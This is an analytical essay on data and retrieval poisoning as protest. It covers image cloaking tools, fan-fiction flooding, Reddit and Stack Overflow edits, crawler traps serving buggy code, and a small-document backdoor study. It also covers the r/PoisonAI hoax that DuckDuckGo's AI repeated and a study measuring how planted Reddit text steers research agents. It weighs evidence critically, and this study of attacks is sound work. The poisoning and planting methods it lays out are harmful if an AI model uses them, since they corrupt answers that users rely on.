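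The altered pictures then have to reach a model. Shawn Shan, the first author of both papers, confirmed to The Markup in *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023) that Nightshade does nothing about pictures already scraped, and works only if someone posts an altered picture and a developer later collects it. The developer also has to keep the picture in the training data. The Chicago team warned Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing the paper.

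If one Nightshade download in a hundred had put a single altered dragon into a training set, that would make 16,000 dragons, slightly more than my rough estimate of what a large model would take. An effect is therefore conceivable, but the downloads can't show whether it happened. On the evidence ladder, both programs do well in tests, and little is known beyond them:

| Question | Glaze | Nightshade |
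|---|---|---|
| Did the group alter data? | Yes: artists have posted protected works, starting with a painting by Karla Ortiz | Very likely, given the downloads, but the number of pictures is unknown |
| Did the operator collect the altered data? | Yes in tests; otherwise unknown | Unknown for commercial developers |
| Did training or retrieval use it? | Yes in tests, including the one on Scenario's service; otherwise unknown | Yes in the researchers' own models; unknown for commercial ones |
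| Did outputs change? | Yes in the same tests, though cleaning can undo much of the effect | Yes in the researchers' own models; unknown for commercial ones |
| Did the group reach its aim? | Unknown: there is no count of imitations prevented | Unknown: no licensing deal can be traced to it |

The models in these tests are also several years old, and newer ones may respond differently.

Artists have also gained some protection without altering their pictures. In March 2025, ChatGPT users posted many pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. OpenAI then announced that it would block some requests for the styles of living artists, according to the LightShed project's website. This rule applied to prompts and is not evidence that altered pictures had affected the model.

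### Blocking collectors, and protecting voices

Kudurru, a program from the start-up Spawning, detects attempts to download large numbers of images from a website. The artist can then block the visitor or send different pictures from the ones requested. A site that uses Kudurru therefore has some evidence on the second question of the ladder, which Glaze users lack. More than a thousand websites had joined Kudurru's network when AFP reported on it.

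Blocking is a data strike, while sending the wrong pictures is a crude form of poisoning that mismatches images and captions. Shan and colleagues' filter caught most such mismatches, so blocking may well be more dependable. AFP gives no test results for either method, and Spawning's co-founder Jordan Meyer describes what the software can do but doesn't show that it has changed a model.

Researchers at Washington University in Missouri have developed AntiFake, which adds inaudible noise to a voice recording and is meant to stop software from imitating the speaker. Zhiyuan Yu, the doctoral student behind it, told AFP that it makes imitation "impossible". That is a much bolder claim than the Glaze Project makes for pictures, and AFP reports no experiment to support it. Hönig and colleagues expect audio protections to have the same weakness as those for images, because nobody can update a recording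 that an imitator has already saved.

AntiFake counts as poisoning only if an imitator trains a model on the altered recording, not if the imitator gives it to an already trained model as a sample to copy. Yu said the method could also be applied to songs, but at the time of the report people had used it only for speech.

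## Writing and code: protest texts, deleted posts and traps for web crawlers

An illustrator can alter a drawing in ways his customers won't notice, but a writer can't easily do the same. Language models learn from the words that people read, so text that misleads a model will usually mislead readers too. Readers can ignore obvious nonsense, but developers can also filter it out.

Protesters have tried several ways to get around this problem. Fan-fiction writers published strange new stories, and members of Reddit and Stack Overflow overwrote posts they had made years before. More recently, website owners have put corrupted pages where people won't see them but crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) may find them.

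### The fan-fiction flood of 2023

Fan fiction is stories that fans write, usually without payment, about characters from existing books, films and television series. In December 2022, a Reddit post accused Sudowrite, an AI writing tool, of using stories from the Archive of Our Own (AO3), a large fan-fiction site. According to Fanlore's *AO3 & AI Generated Content*, a significant number of AO3's users then began hiding their stories from anyone without an account.

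*Revolts break out against AI* (Frenkel and Thompson, 2023) describes a protest in June 2023 in which dozens of writers posted irreverent stories, hoping to swamp and confuse the services that collect text for AI companies. Kit Loffstadt, a voice actor from South Yorkshire who had been sharing stories online for more than 20 years, helped to organise it. In May she had learned that a data company had copied her stories for the technology behind ChatGPT, and she had locked her account.

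This was probably the same protest as Knot In My Name, or part of it. That campaign called for more stories in the Omegaverse, a genre of erotic fan fiction that gives human characters the mating biology of wolves. The campaign's name puns on a sexual term from the genre. Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* cites a TechCrunch article from 13 June 2023 about writers "trolling" AI systems with such stories. The idea was that a company hoping to sell a respectable writing tool would not want it to learn the genre's vocabulary.

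Nobody has published a count of the stories. If 50 writers each posted ten stories of 5,000 words, they would have added 2.5 million words, or roughly 3.3 million tokens. Frenkel and Thompson put the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at 500 billion tokens, so the protest would have made up about 0.0007% of a dataset that size. Elizabeth Minkel, a host of the podcast Fansplaining, said in the episode *Artificial Fandom Intelligence 2* that AO3 alone had about 11 million stories at the time.

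The writers also faced a problem with timing. The Organization for Transformative Works, the non-profit behind AO3, had found stories from the site in Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web that developers use for training. In December 2022 it added code asking Common Crawl not to collect AO3 again. But it could not remove stories from existing datasets, as it explained in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*. If Common Crawl respected the request, its newer copies missed any protest stories on AO3, while the ordinary fan fiction stayed in the older ones.

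Locking and flooding work against each other. A writer who locks her stories is on a data strike and wants crawlers to get nothing, while a writer who floods a site needs crawlers to collect as much as possible. AO3's request to Common Crawl helped writers who lock their stories and hindered those who flood the site.

Even if a developer did collect the stories, they might not harm a model trained on them. Training on more Omegaverse fiction makes a language model better at writing it. There is no reason to expect the model to get worse at anything else, since the stories don't make false claims about factual subjects. A company that dislikes the results can also easily find and remove the stories by searching for the genre's distinctive terms.

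Some fans opposed the campaign because joining it seemed like admitting that the companies had already won. Minkel and her co-host, Flourish Klink, found it funny but did not expect much from it. Klink compared locking one's own stories to composting to fight global warming, which is worth doing but does not replace government action. They advised locking stories or taking them offline, though they thought it was probably too late for anything already posted.

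A protest collection on AO3 contained 26 works in July 2023, about one in 420,000 of the site's stories. Its title was directed at the Organization for Transformative Works rather than an AI company, because a remark by the chair of the organisation's legal committee had angered many fans. The writers wanted the organisation to change its policy, which did not require them to affect a model.

### Reddit users who overwrote their comments

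Reddit's users initially had a different grievance, the company's plan to charge for its API, which lets outside programs read and post on the site. The plan, announced in April 2023, threatened popular apps and tools for moderators, and more than 7,000 forums shut temporarily in protest. AI was part of the dispute because developers had used the free API to collect text for language models, and Reddit wanted them to pay.

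During the dispute, some users ran scripts that replaced each of their old comments with other text and then deleted it. Nobody knows how many did so, or how many wanted to spoil training data, which is poisoning, rather than leave nothing behind for Reddit, which is a data strike. Both produce the same gap in a thread.

Several users then reported that their comments had come back, and suspected Reddit of restoring them from a backup. Some of these comments may never have been deleted, because some scripts reached only a person's most recent 1,000 comments, and comments in forums that had shut for the protest did not appear in the user's profile until the forums reopened. But one user said that comments deleted by hand had returned weeks later, which neither of these limits explains. These are users' own accounts, and they do not establish whether Reddit restored anything deliberately.

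Editing or deleting old Reddit posts may make no difference to an AI developer, because other people had copied the site years earlier. *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021), a study of banned forums, used 733 million posts and 6.2 billion comments from December 2005 to September 2019. The researchers took them from Pushshift, an archive that saved items soon after users posted them, and they warn that the data may lack later changes. Rewriting a 2016 comment in 2023 would not have changed the copy in this collection.

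The archive is missing posts and comments that people deleted before Pushshift copied them. A protest can therefore affect a copy only if it happens before the copy is made, and few people object to a use of their comments that nobody has thought of yet.

The other difficulty is scale. A very active user with 5,000 comments supplied fewer than one in a million of those 6.2 billion, and ten thousand such users would account for about 0.8%. Gibberish from all of them would be a nuisance, but a developer who noticed and discarded it would still have more than 99% of the comments.

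ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* reports that users' attempts to delete their posts or turn them into gibberish had had little effect, and that Reddit did not try to punish the protesters. The company later made agreements with OpenAI and Google. In September 2026 it announced that it would close its public API that November, which will make it harder for outsiders to collect new comments without permission.

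### Stack Overflow's suspensions

Stack Overflow, a site where volunteers answer programming questions, reacted much more firmly. In May 2024 it announced an agreement giving OpenAI access to its archive of questions and answers. Some contributors objected that nobody had asked them. The site did not let them delete their posts, so they edited the posts instead.

One Stack Overflow user replaced his highest-rated answers with a protest message. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* quotes his complaint that moderators restored the originals within an hour and suspended his account for seven days. Other users described similar penalties. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the moderators regarded answers as part of a collective work and held that contributors could remove them only in exceptional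 cases. The site's terms also give it permanent permission to use what contributors post and to let others use it.

Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the protesters numbered in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. He had an incentive to make the protest sound small. Counting people may also understate the protest's scale, since a few hundred experts could have written many of the answers that programmers consult most. He did not give the number of edited answers, which would be more informative.

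The agreement made poisoning especially difficult because OpenAI would receive the text directly from Stack Overflow, which sold the data and could also check it, reverse the edits and suspend the users who made them. On Reddit or a fan-fiction site, a crawler might have copied a defaced post before anyone restored it.

What a developer gets after a protest therefore depends on where the text comes from:

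| Source of the training text | What the developer receives |
|---|---|
| An archive made before the protest | The original post |
| A licensed feed from the platform | The original, if the platform has reversed the edit |
| A new crawl of the public site | The altered post, unless someone has restored it |
| A new crawl by a company that obeys a request to stay away | Nothing |

Only the third route carries the alteration. It is also the route that platforms are closing, partly because they now charge for the others.

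A few hundred experts who quietly stopped answering questions on Stack Overflow might harm the company more than the protest messages did. They would break no rule, and the moderators, who can restore old answers, would have nothing to reverse. Chandrasekar told the Associated Press that in five years the site would be one of very few places with "truly authentic, original human thought", which suggests that its value to AI companies depends on future answers. Andy Rotering, a software developer who had used the site daily for 15 years, worried that the company might be harming its greatest resource, the people who contribute. However, if those experts stopped answering, the programmers who come to the site for help would also lose out.

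### How a crawler trap works

Unlike a Reddit user, a website's owner decides what the server sends to each visitor. The owner can show people the ordinary site and send suspected crawlers something else.

A typical trap begins with links that do not appear on the screen. Human visitors never click them, but a crawler that follows every link in a page's code will request the pages behind them. The server responds by generating a page that contains more hidden links, corrupted text, or both.

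*Miasma*, a free program for website owners, does both. Each page it produces contains five links back to the trap by default, each leading to another such page. A crawler that followed them all would have nearly ten million addresses to visit after ten steps. The program generates each page only when a crawler requests it, and limits how many requests it handles at once so that the trap doesn't use up the owner's computing power.

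The endless links waste a crawler's time, and the corrupted text is meant to damage a model. The first aim is easier to achieve, because the time is lost whether or not anyone later trains a model on the made-up pages. The site's owner can also see the crawler fetching these pages, because the server records each request. But a well-designed crawler limits how many pages it takes from one site, so a crawler with a limit of 1,000 wastes at most 1,000 requests there.

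Damage to a model depends on what happens after a crawler collects the data, which the site's owner can't see. A server log with 50,000 requests for trap pages shows that someone collected the data, but not that anyone trained a model on it.

The two aims can also conflict. Millions of pages from one small website that link only to each other are unusual, and an operator who notices them may discard everything from that address. This would suit an owner who wants to keep his real pages out of a training set, but not one who hopes to corrupt it.

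Most sites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers should not visit, though compliance is voluntary. A version from the internet company Cloudflare lists the whole site as off limits to eight named crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Common Crawl. Crawlers that obey this version never reach any trap on the site.

### Poison Fountain

Most crawler traps are a form of self-defence, but the founders of Poison Fountain say they want to damage machine intelligence systems because they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. The project began in January 2026 and supplies corrupted training data for other people's websites. Futurism, citing the technology site The Register, describes its aim as cutting off the AI industry's supply of usable data.

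Poison Fountain asks website owners to hide links to its material in their own pages. A crawler that follows one receives code with logic errors and other bugs. Each further request can return more, and the project promises a practically endless supply.

A logic error is a mistake that doesn't stop a program from running. For example, a hotel's booking program might leave the last night of each stay off the bill. The computer reports no fault, so the hotel finds out only when it checks the accounts. A language model trained on enough programs with this mistake might begin to repeat it.

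The word "enough" matters because the mistakes in an endless supply of faulty code presumably vary. One program leaves out the last night, another rounds prices the wrong way and a third mixes up two customers. Unlike Nightshade's pictures, these bugs push the model in different directions. They might make it slightly less reliable in general, but probably only if they made up a far larger share of the data.

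Code is also easier to check than prose. A developer can run a program on examples with known answers and discard it if the results are wrong, but no equally simple test can tell a bad story from a good one. Testing takes computing power, and many code snippets on the web come without known answers, so some deliberate bugs would get through, adding to the many that programmers have already published by accident.

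#### Who is behind it

An anonymous source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies, and Futurism offers no independent evidence for this. If it is true, the members would know how their employers collect and clean data. The claim is also good publicity for the project.

The same source said that regulation could no longer stop the technology because it had already spread around the world, and that only weapons were left. This is an odd argument for poisoning, because if the technology has spread, so have finished models, which new training data cannot damage. At most, the project could affect models that companies have yet to train, and a company unhappy with a new model could keep using the old one.

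#### The add-ons and their reach

Other programmers have made the material easier to use. Miasma fetches it from Poison Fountain by default and surrounds it with endless links. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for the forum software Discourse, puts hidden links on every page generated for logged-out visitors. It stores a set of corrupted pages and replaces them at least once a day. The add-on's maker has no connection with Poison Fountain and warns forum owners that they will be trusting, and passing on, whatever that project sends. The default settings therefore allow only plain text.

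By default the add-on also lists the corrupted pages in robots.txt as off limits, so only crawlers that ignore the file receive faulty code. This is a fair arrangement for a forum owner who wants AI companies' crawlers to go away, and it avoids harming search engines or researchers who follow the rules. It is a serious weakness for Poison Fountain, which aims to have those crawlers take as much poisoned data as they can, because a large AI company can avoid the poison by obeying robots.txt.

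The add-on's maker also points out that a forum's owner can use the trap to detect crawlers and block any address that keeps requesting the hidden pages. A blocked crawler can no longer collect the forum's real discussions or the corrupted code.

There is little evidence that websites have adopted these tools. The announcement of the forum add-on had attracted eight likes, and Miasma was still at an early version, 0.1.14. Neither figure shows how many websites use the material. Futurism wrote that it was unclear whether the method would spread widely and whether AI companies could easily filter out the results.

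Poison Fountain has produced altered data, and some people have built ways to distribute it. It is unknown whether any AI company has collected the code, trained on it or released a worse model because of it. An outsider who noticed that a new model wrote buggy code could not trace the bugs to the project, because models made programming mistakes long before it existed.

### What small numbers of documents can do

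Supporters of text poisoning can cite laboratory experiments in which very small amounts of poisoned data affected models. AIhub, a website about AI research, describes one in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered dataset were more likely to spread harmful errors.

The fan-fiction writers' imagined 3.3 million tokens would come close to that share, at about two-thirds of 0.001% of GPT-3's training text. But the medical researchers filled their share with falsehoods about medicine and then looked for errors on the same subject, whereas the fan-fiction writers' stories had no false belief in common. The share of data that a group controls is a poor guide to its effect on a model unless the group's texts all teach the model something similar.

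The amounts also grow with the dataset. For a model with 11 trillion training tokens, 0.001% is 110 million tokens, or about 110,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each. A program could write these quickly, but a few dozen volunteers could not.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of several sizes. A hidden trigger is a very particular kind of change, so the result doesn't show that protesters could ruin a commercial chatbot with 250 false web pages.

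The documents in such an attack all share a rare mark and, like the freelancers' profiles with the dash, face almost no competing data. Suppose instead that 250 people each publish a false claim of their own choice, and one of them writes that Paris is in Belgium. Her page competes with a vast number of pages that put Paris in France, and the other 249 pages don't support it.

A trigger also has no effect on people who never type it. It would therefore be useless to a fan-fiction writer who wants the company to stop taking her stories, or to a programmer who wants the chatbot to give everyone bad advice, though it could be very useful to a criminal who plans to use it later.

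Unlike a researcher's page, a protester's page must first be collected by a crawler and kept when the developer cleans the data. The result is a warning to developers that a small, coordinated set of documents can matter even in a very large dataset, but it does not show how many pages a protest would need.

### What cleaning removes

Developers clean web text because much of it is repetitive or rubbish, and the same cleaning makes many protests ineffective.

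Deduplication removes repeated texts, which weakens the repetition that collectives rely on. If 300 people paste the same protest message over their answers, the developer may keep one copy and delete the other 299. The usual software also checks for near-copies, so changing a name or a date may not prevent the message's removal. The freelancers' dash avoids this problem because each résumé containing it is different.

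Quality filtering removes text that seems unlikely to be useful. One common approach uses a small language model to measure how predictable each text is. "The valve leaks because the washer has worn out" is fairly predictable, while a random list of words is not, so a Reddit comment that a script has turned into gibberish is among the easiest items to catch. Well-written irreverent stories would be much harder to catch because they resemble other fiction, which also makes them less likely to do damage.

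Poison Fountain's code lies somewhere between the two, since it looks normal but contains mistakes. Another weakness is that anyone can request its material, so an AI company could collect thousands of examples and train a detector on them. Foerster and colleagues did this with Nightshade's pictures and recognised nearly all of them. Nobody has shown that this method would work as well for faulty code, and programs with subtle errors may be harder to tell from ordinary ones than altered pictures are from clean ones.

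A strict filter will discard some real poems, dialect and experimental fiction along with the gibberish, but loosening it will let some corrupted text through. Losing a little good text matters less to a developer with trillions of tokens than to a small research group with a modest collection.

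## Online communities and the answers of AI search

A group can influence AI search, in which a language model summarises web pages that match a question, much faster than it can influence a model through training data. A planted page can change an answer within days, and anyone can check by typing in the question.

### Tay and Glorbo

Two older cases, neither involving a search engine, show how much a group's influence depends on which part of a system it reaches. In 2016, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay began posting racist messages after users sent it abusive material. If Tay learned to do this from its users, they had poisoned its training data. But a chatbot can also post an offensive sentence because a user has just told it to repeat one, which leaves the model unchanged. Microsoft withdrew Tay so soon that there was little time to find out whether the abuse had any lasting effect.

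In 2023, players of the online game World of Warcraft suspected that a gaming site was automatically turning their Reddit discussions into articles. They posted excitedly about the arrival of "Glorbo", which did not exist, and the site published an article about it. The players had affected the site's input, and nothing suggests that any model learned about Glorbo. But the article presented their joke as news outside the forum.

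### The rabies story

The Reddit forum r/PoisonAI began in January 2026. Its anonymous moderator told the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) that it was created only out of hatred of generative AI. Members post absurd news, such as a ruling that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup, and reply to each other as if it were true.

Reports disagree about the forum's size. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reported 45,000 subscribers, Exame reported 34,000 users in mid-August, and AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* reported 46,000 followers a few days later. The forum is unlikely to have lost a quarter of its members and regained them within a week, so the outlets probably counted different things. None of these figures shows how many people write the posts. Futurism found many dozens of posts on the forum's most popular subject,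 which a few dozen people could have written.

That subject was a story that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. In June members added the claim that President Trump had died on 7 June after Vance bit him. In this version, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told Trump that the bite would give him superpowers. One post quoted by AdNews gave Vance's year of birth as 2001 and his age as 205.

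WKNA49, a website that looks like a local West Virginia broadcaster's, then ran the story as news. Tom's Guide describes it as an official news channel, but Exame calls it a fake local news site, and Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) adds that it appears to be run mostly by AI. If that is right, WKNA49 repeated the forum's joke much as the gaming site repeated Glorbo. The reports don't establish who owns the site or whether the owner knew the story was a joke.

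By 25 June the search engine DuckDuckGo was presenting the story as fact in its AI feature, Search Assist. Futurism published a screenshot of the feature's response to a question about when Trump died of rabies. The response gave the date as 7 June and described the bite and Kennedy's advice. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), it cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. Futurism noted that the ABC report was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies and did not mention Trump.

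Neither of these two sources was Reddit. The screenshot suggests that the story reached DuckDuckGo's users mainly through WKNA49, although Tom's Guide attributes the answer to Reddit and Search Assist may also have processed some of the forum's posts. The best-known success of the forum's tens of thousands of members may therefore have depended on a single website that none of them controlled.

DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". The company corrected the answer and promised updates, though the AI Incident Database does not record what the updates would change. Tom's Guide confirmed that the false answer no longer appeared.

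Other systems did better with the same material. Futurism found members complaining, in character, that various AI models described Vance as alive and labelled the claim of his death satirical misinformation.

### Why this is retrieval poisoning

OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text in a public register of AI incidents, puts the false answer down to poisoned training. DuckDuckGo gives a different picture of how the feature works on its help pages. Search Assist scans the web for relevant content, generates a short answer from what it finds, and links to one or two sources. A planted story would therefore reach the user in these steps:

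1. Members post the story, and another website may copy it.
2. A crawler copies these pages into the search engine's index, the database in which it looks things up.
3. Someone asks about Trump and rabies, and the engine selects a few pages that match the question.
4. A language model receives the text of those pages along with the question and writes a summary.
5. The user sees the summary and the links.

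The model's parameters stay the same throughout.

The dates also count against the training explanation. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, lists five outside models that DuckDuckGo uses for its AI tools. At least three of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-120b, came out in 2025, before the forum existed. Only 18 days passed between the invented date of death and the press reports. Whichever of the five wrote the answer, that would be very little time for a developer to collect the posts, train a model on them and release it, and for DuckDuckGo to adopt it.

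Teddy Ferdinand, a security specialist whose analysis Exame reports, distinguishes this case from hallucination, in which a model produces something that its sources don't support. Here the sources did support the answer, because somebody had falsified them, and Ferdinand concludes that the model may have been working correctly. This is a little generous, because the article described a president accepting a bite in the hope of superpowers. A system that can summarise such an article ought to be able to flag it as implausible, as the models that labelled it satire evidently could.

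### Why it can work within days

Groups need to plant far fewer pages to influence AI search than to influence a model through training. The 200 freelancers had to outnumber everyone else on the site who used their unusual dash. A planted page about Trump's rabies only has to be among the few pages that the engine selects for one question. Search Assist links to only one or two sources, so a single page can make up half or all of the evidence that users see.

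A hoax page may also have no competitors. Newspapers do not report that the president hasn't died of rabies, so before the press covered the hoax, a page that said he had was an excellent match for the question.

Repetition can then make a weak story look well supported. Ferdinand points out that ten pages with the same lie may all derive from one post, but a system that treats repetition as a sign of credibility will count them as ten sources. He also describes how AI summaries launder claims. An anonymous forum post has visible warning signs, such as bad writing and contradictions, but the summary removes them and presents the claim in neutral prose with references.

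A later field test supports the estimate of days. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported in October that researchers posted about a made-up concept on websites that AI search tools tend to cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Most of the researchers' other topics failed. Those failures are useful evidence because r/PoisonAI's record contains only successes, since journalists naturally write about the story that worked. Its members have also claimed that blue whales are orange and that people can grow a house by watering a brick, and nobody has counted how many such stories failed.

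### Why it can vanish as quickly, or fail to

The operator of a search engine can remove a false answer without retraining a model, by deleting the source page from its index, blocking the website, or switching off AI answers for that question. The forum's moderators or the website's owner can also take the page down, although a copy may stay in the index until the crawler returns. In the rabies case, press reports probably helped, since anyone who now searches for Trump and rabies will find articles about a hoax.

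Other false answers last much longer. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) describes how the AI search service Perplexity reported a September 2025 update to Google's ranking system that had never happened. Both citations led to AI-generated articles on marketing agencies' blogs. Months later, ChatGPT and Google's AI features would still describe the update's supposed changes, although a follow-up question could lead a model to answer that the update didn't exist. The article's theory is that the false claim began on one AI-generated page and other automated sites copied it.

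This happened without a campaign, and it suggests that how long a false answer lasts depends heavily on who notices it. A false report of a president's death attracts reporters within weeks, while a made-up change to Google's rankings bothers only the few people who know it is false. r/PoisonAI's members would presumably have enjoyed spreading a duller claim less, but it would probably have lasted longer.

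### The joke that Google recognised

The forum also invented Dr. Poi Sonai, whose name sounds like "Doctor Poison AI". A member introduced him in a mock obituary as an expert on language models who made a good grilled cheese sandwich and had invented the seahorse emoji. No such emoji has ever existed, though many people are sure they remember it.

Exame searched for him on Google in August 2026. Google first suggested a different spelling, then displayed an AI-generated answer that described him as a fictional comic character and an internet meme from platforms such as Reddit and Instagram. The answer included a date of origin and a list of related themes. It also mentioned real doctors with similar names, including an orthopaedist in São Paulo, and its sources included a website for booking medical appointments.

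The two cases compare as follows:

| Question | The rabies story | Dr. Poi Sonai |
|---|---|---|
| Did the group alter data? | Yes: members published dozens of posts | Yes: a member published the obituary |
| Did the operator collect the altered data? | Yes, at least in WKNA49's version | Very likely: Google's answer traced the character to Reddit |
| Did training or retrieval use it? | Retrieval did; training is unknown | Retrieval very likely did; training is unknown |
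| Did outputs change? | Yes, until DuckDuckGo corrected the answer | Yes: Google described someone who would otherwise have been unknown to it |
| Did the group reach its aim? | Briefly | Doubtful |

Exame uses Dr. Poi Sonai to show that a search engine can make a forum joke sound authoritative. The answer looks foolish for citing a medical website, but its main statement was correct, and someone who wondered whether he was real would have learned that he wasn't. Exame does not report that Google repeated the claim about the emoji, which would have been better evidence of deception. The attempt succeeded if members only wanted their joke to show up in Google's answers, but not if they wanted those answers to spread falsehoods.

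The rabies story passed the stricter test, but possibly reached very few people. Futurism's screenshot shows a question that already assumed Trump had died of rabies, and few people would ask it unless they had heard the joke. The screenshot does not show what Search Assist displayed to someone who asked for news about the president. DuckDuckGo has not published how many users saw the answer. Its share of the world search market is 0.67%, against 91.25% for Google, according to figures in Exame.

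### What would show that a model had learned the story

The posts may still end up in training data. Exame reports that Google pays Reddit $60 million a year to train its models on the site's conversations, so Google probably receives the posts whether or not it keeps them. A wrong answer from a search engine, or from a chatbot that can search the web, is not evidence of damage to a model, although a headline in AdNews describes such groups as "lobotomising" AI systems. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that chatbots described an invented disease as real after researchers published information about it. That result alone does not show whether the chatbots learned about the disease in training or found it by searching the web.

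To show that a false claim had entered a model's weights, or parameters, someone would have to rule out retrieval and guessing:

- The tester switches off web search. With a model that anyone can download, the tester can run it on a computer with no internet connection.
- The tester asks neutral questions, such as whether Vance is alive. A model that is asked when he died may simply go along with the premise.
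- The tester also asks about a similar story that nobody has ever published, such as Trump's death from cholera. If the model accepts that too, its acceptance of the rabies story means little.
- The tester puts the same questions to an older version of the model, whose training data ended before January 2026.

A claim that passed all four checks would very probably have come from training. The checks would not show whether the forum, WKNA49 or some other page had supplied it, but the developer could search its training data for the source. Training the model twice, with and without the posts, would show whether it learned the claim from them, but only a developer could afford this for a large model. No one has published such results for r/PoisonAI's stories.

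Training might also teach a model the opposite of what the forum intended. By the time a developer next collects data from the web, it will contain articles by Futurism, Gizmodo and others that describe the rabies story as a hoax. A model trained on these articles may learn to explain what r/PoisonAI is. The developer can also exclude the whole forum, which is far easier than finding individual bad pages, especially since the forum's name states its purpose.

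### One altered page and many questions

The forum's successes do not show how often a planted text works, but three Cornell Tech researchers measured this under controlled conditions in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026). They studied programs that split a question into many web searches and write a report with sources. They found that these programs can be manipulated through user-generated content, even though nobody knows in advance what the programs will search for.

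Researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, and more than half of these were on Reddit. With each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that turned up for two or more questions, and one YouTube video turned up for all 11 questions in a group that compared products. Someone who altered such a page could therefore influence answers to questions whose wording they had never seen.

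The researchers then simulated this without changing the live web. Their software ran between the agent and the search engine. Only when a chosen page appeared in the results did the software add about 13 words in favour of a fictional product or business to the search engine's short extract from that page. The researchers counted how many reports mentioned the fictional name.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
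|---|---|---|---|
| One page altered: runs in which the agent received the altered extract | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| One page altered: mentions among those runs | 51% | 49% | 38% |
| One page altered: mentions among all runs | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Three pages altered: mentions among runs with an altered extract | 62% | 52% | 42% |
| Three pages altered: mentions among all runs | 41% | 46% | 33% |

The paper's best-known figure, 38% to 51%, therefore excludes the runs in which the altered page never came up. The abstract incorrectly presents it as the share of reports that cite the planted text. Including those runs lowers the range to 22% to 37%, which is a better estimate of how often one altered page would change a report. With three altered pages, including them lowers the range from 42% to 62% down to 33% to 46%.

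Results varied widely by topic. All three agents fairly readily mentioned a fictional roadside-assistance service. They mentioned a fictional cryptocurrency much less often, and STORM never did, perhaps because language models are more likely to treat unknown cryptocurrencies as suspect. For weight-loss supplements, the planted text never reached an agent because almost no user-written page came up repeatedly.

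How easily an agent was influenced also depended on its design. Co-STORM, which adds every extract it retrieves to its working notes, was the easiest to influence. OmniThink keeps only the passages most similar to the section it is writing, which filtered out some of the planted text. When pages across a whole Reddit forum were altered, the share of runs in which OmniThink was influenced fell to 23% of those in which it received an altered extract.

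In these tests the planted words always appeared in the search engine's extract, although a real engine might display another part of the page. A second experiment avoided this assumption by giving the agents complete Reddit threads, with about 130 words added at the end of each. The additions made up at most 4% of the text the agents received. When an altered thread had come up, 30% to 53% of the reports mentioned the fictional name. Among all reports, the share was 18% to 31%. The abstract attributes this result to an attack on an entire Reddit forum, but the results section gives it for three altered threads.

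#### What the simulation leaves out

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a planted comment would survive a forum's moderators, or how long a search engine would take to index it. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model may be less likely to repeat planted content. The researchers did not attack commercial systems, because that would have required publishing false content where real people could find it, so they could only count the citations in those systems' answers. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-written sites, which suggests it could be vulnerable. OpenAI's equivalent took 0.4% (3 of 748), so an attack through Reddit would probably have little effect on it.

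The simplest defence is to ignore user-written sites altogether. When the researchers blocked eight such sites for Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale, which gives little support to their objection that blocking makes reports worse. They reasonably suspect, however, that the score misses what readers value in first-hand accounts.

Filters did not work well in tests. The planted text was more fluent than ordinary Reddit comments, so a filter that discards improbable text would have removed the real comments first.

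Most of the mathematics of collective action concerns how many people a plan needs, but the study implies that one person with one comment might be enough. An organised group can cover more pages, which raised the success rate, and replace comments that moderators delete. But a group isn't essential, and a company can pay someone to do the same work.

### Companies that promote products through Reddit

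Some companies already post on forums to influence AI answers. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported in June that peptide sellers had spammed a forum for "biohackers", people who experiment on their own bodies, for this purpose. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and enthusiasts take some of them as supplements. Marketers call the practice AI-engine optimisation or generative-engine optimisation, after search-engine optimisation, the older practice of getting websites to the top of search results.

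In response to reports of such spam, Zhang and colleagues extended their simulation to 460 questions from people deciding whether to use particular supplements, and planted a recommendation for a nonexistent compound. Co-STORM received the altered text in 99 runs and recommended or mentioned the compound in 46, or 10% of the 460. The rate was lower than for most other topics, probably because the questions were more varied. The simulation measures what such spam could do to one open-source agent, and does not establish that the peptide sellers changed ChatGPT's or Google's answers or that anyone bought a peptide as a result.

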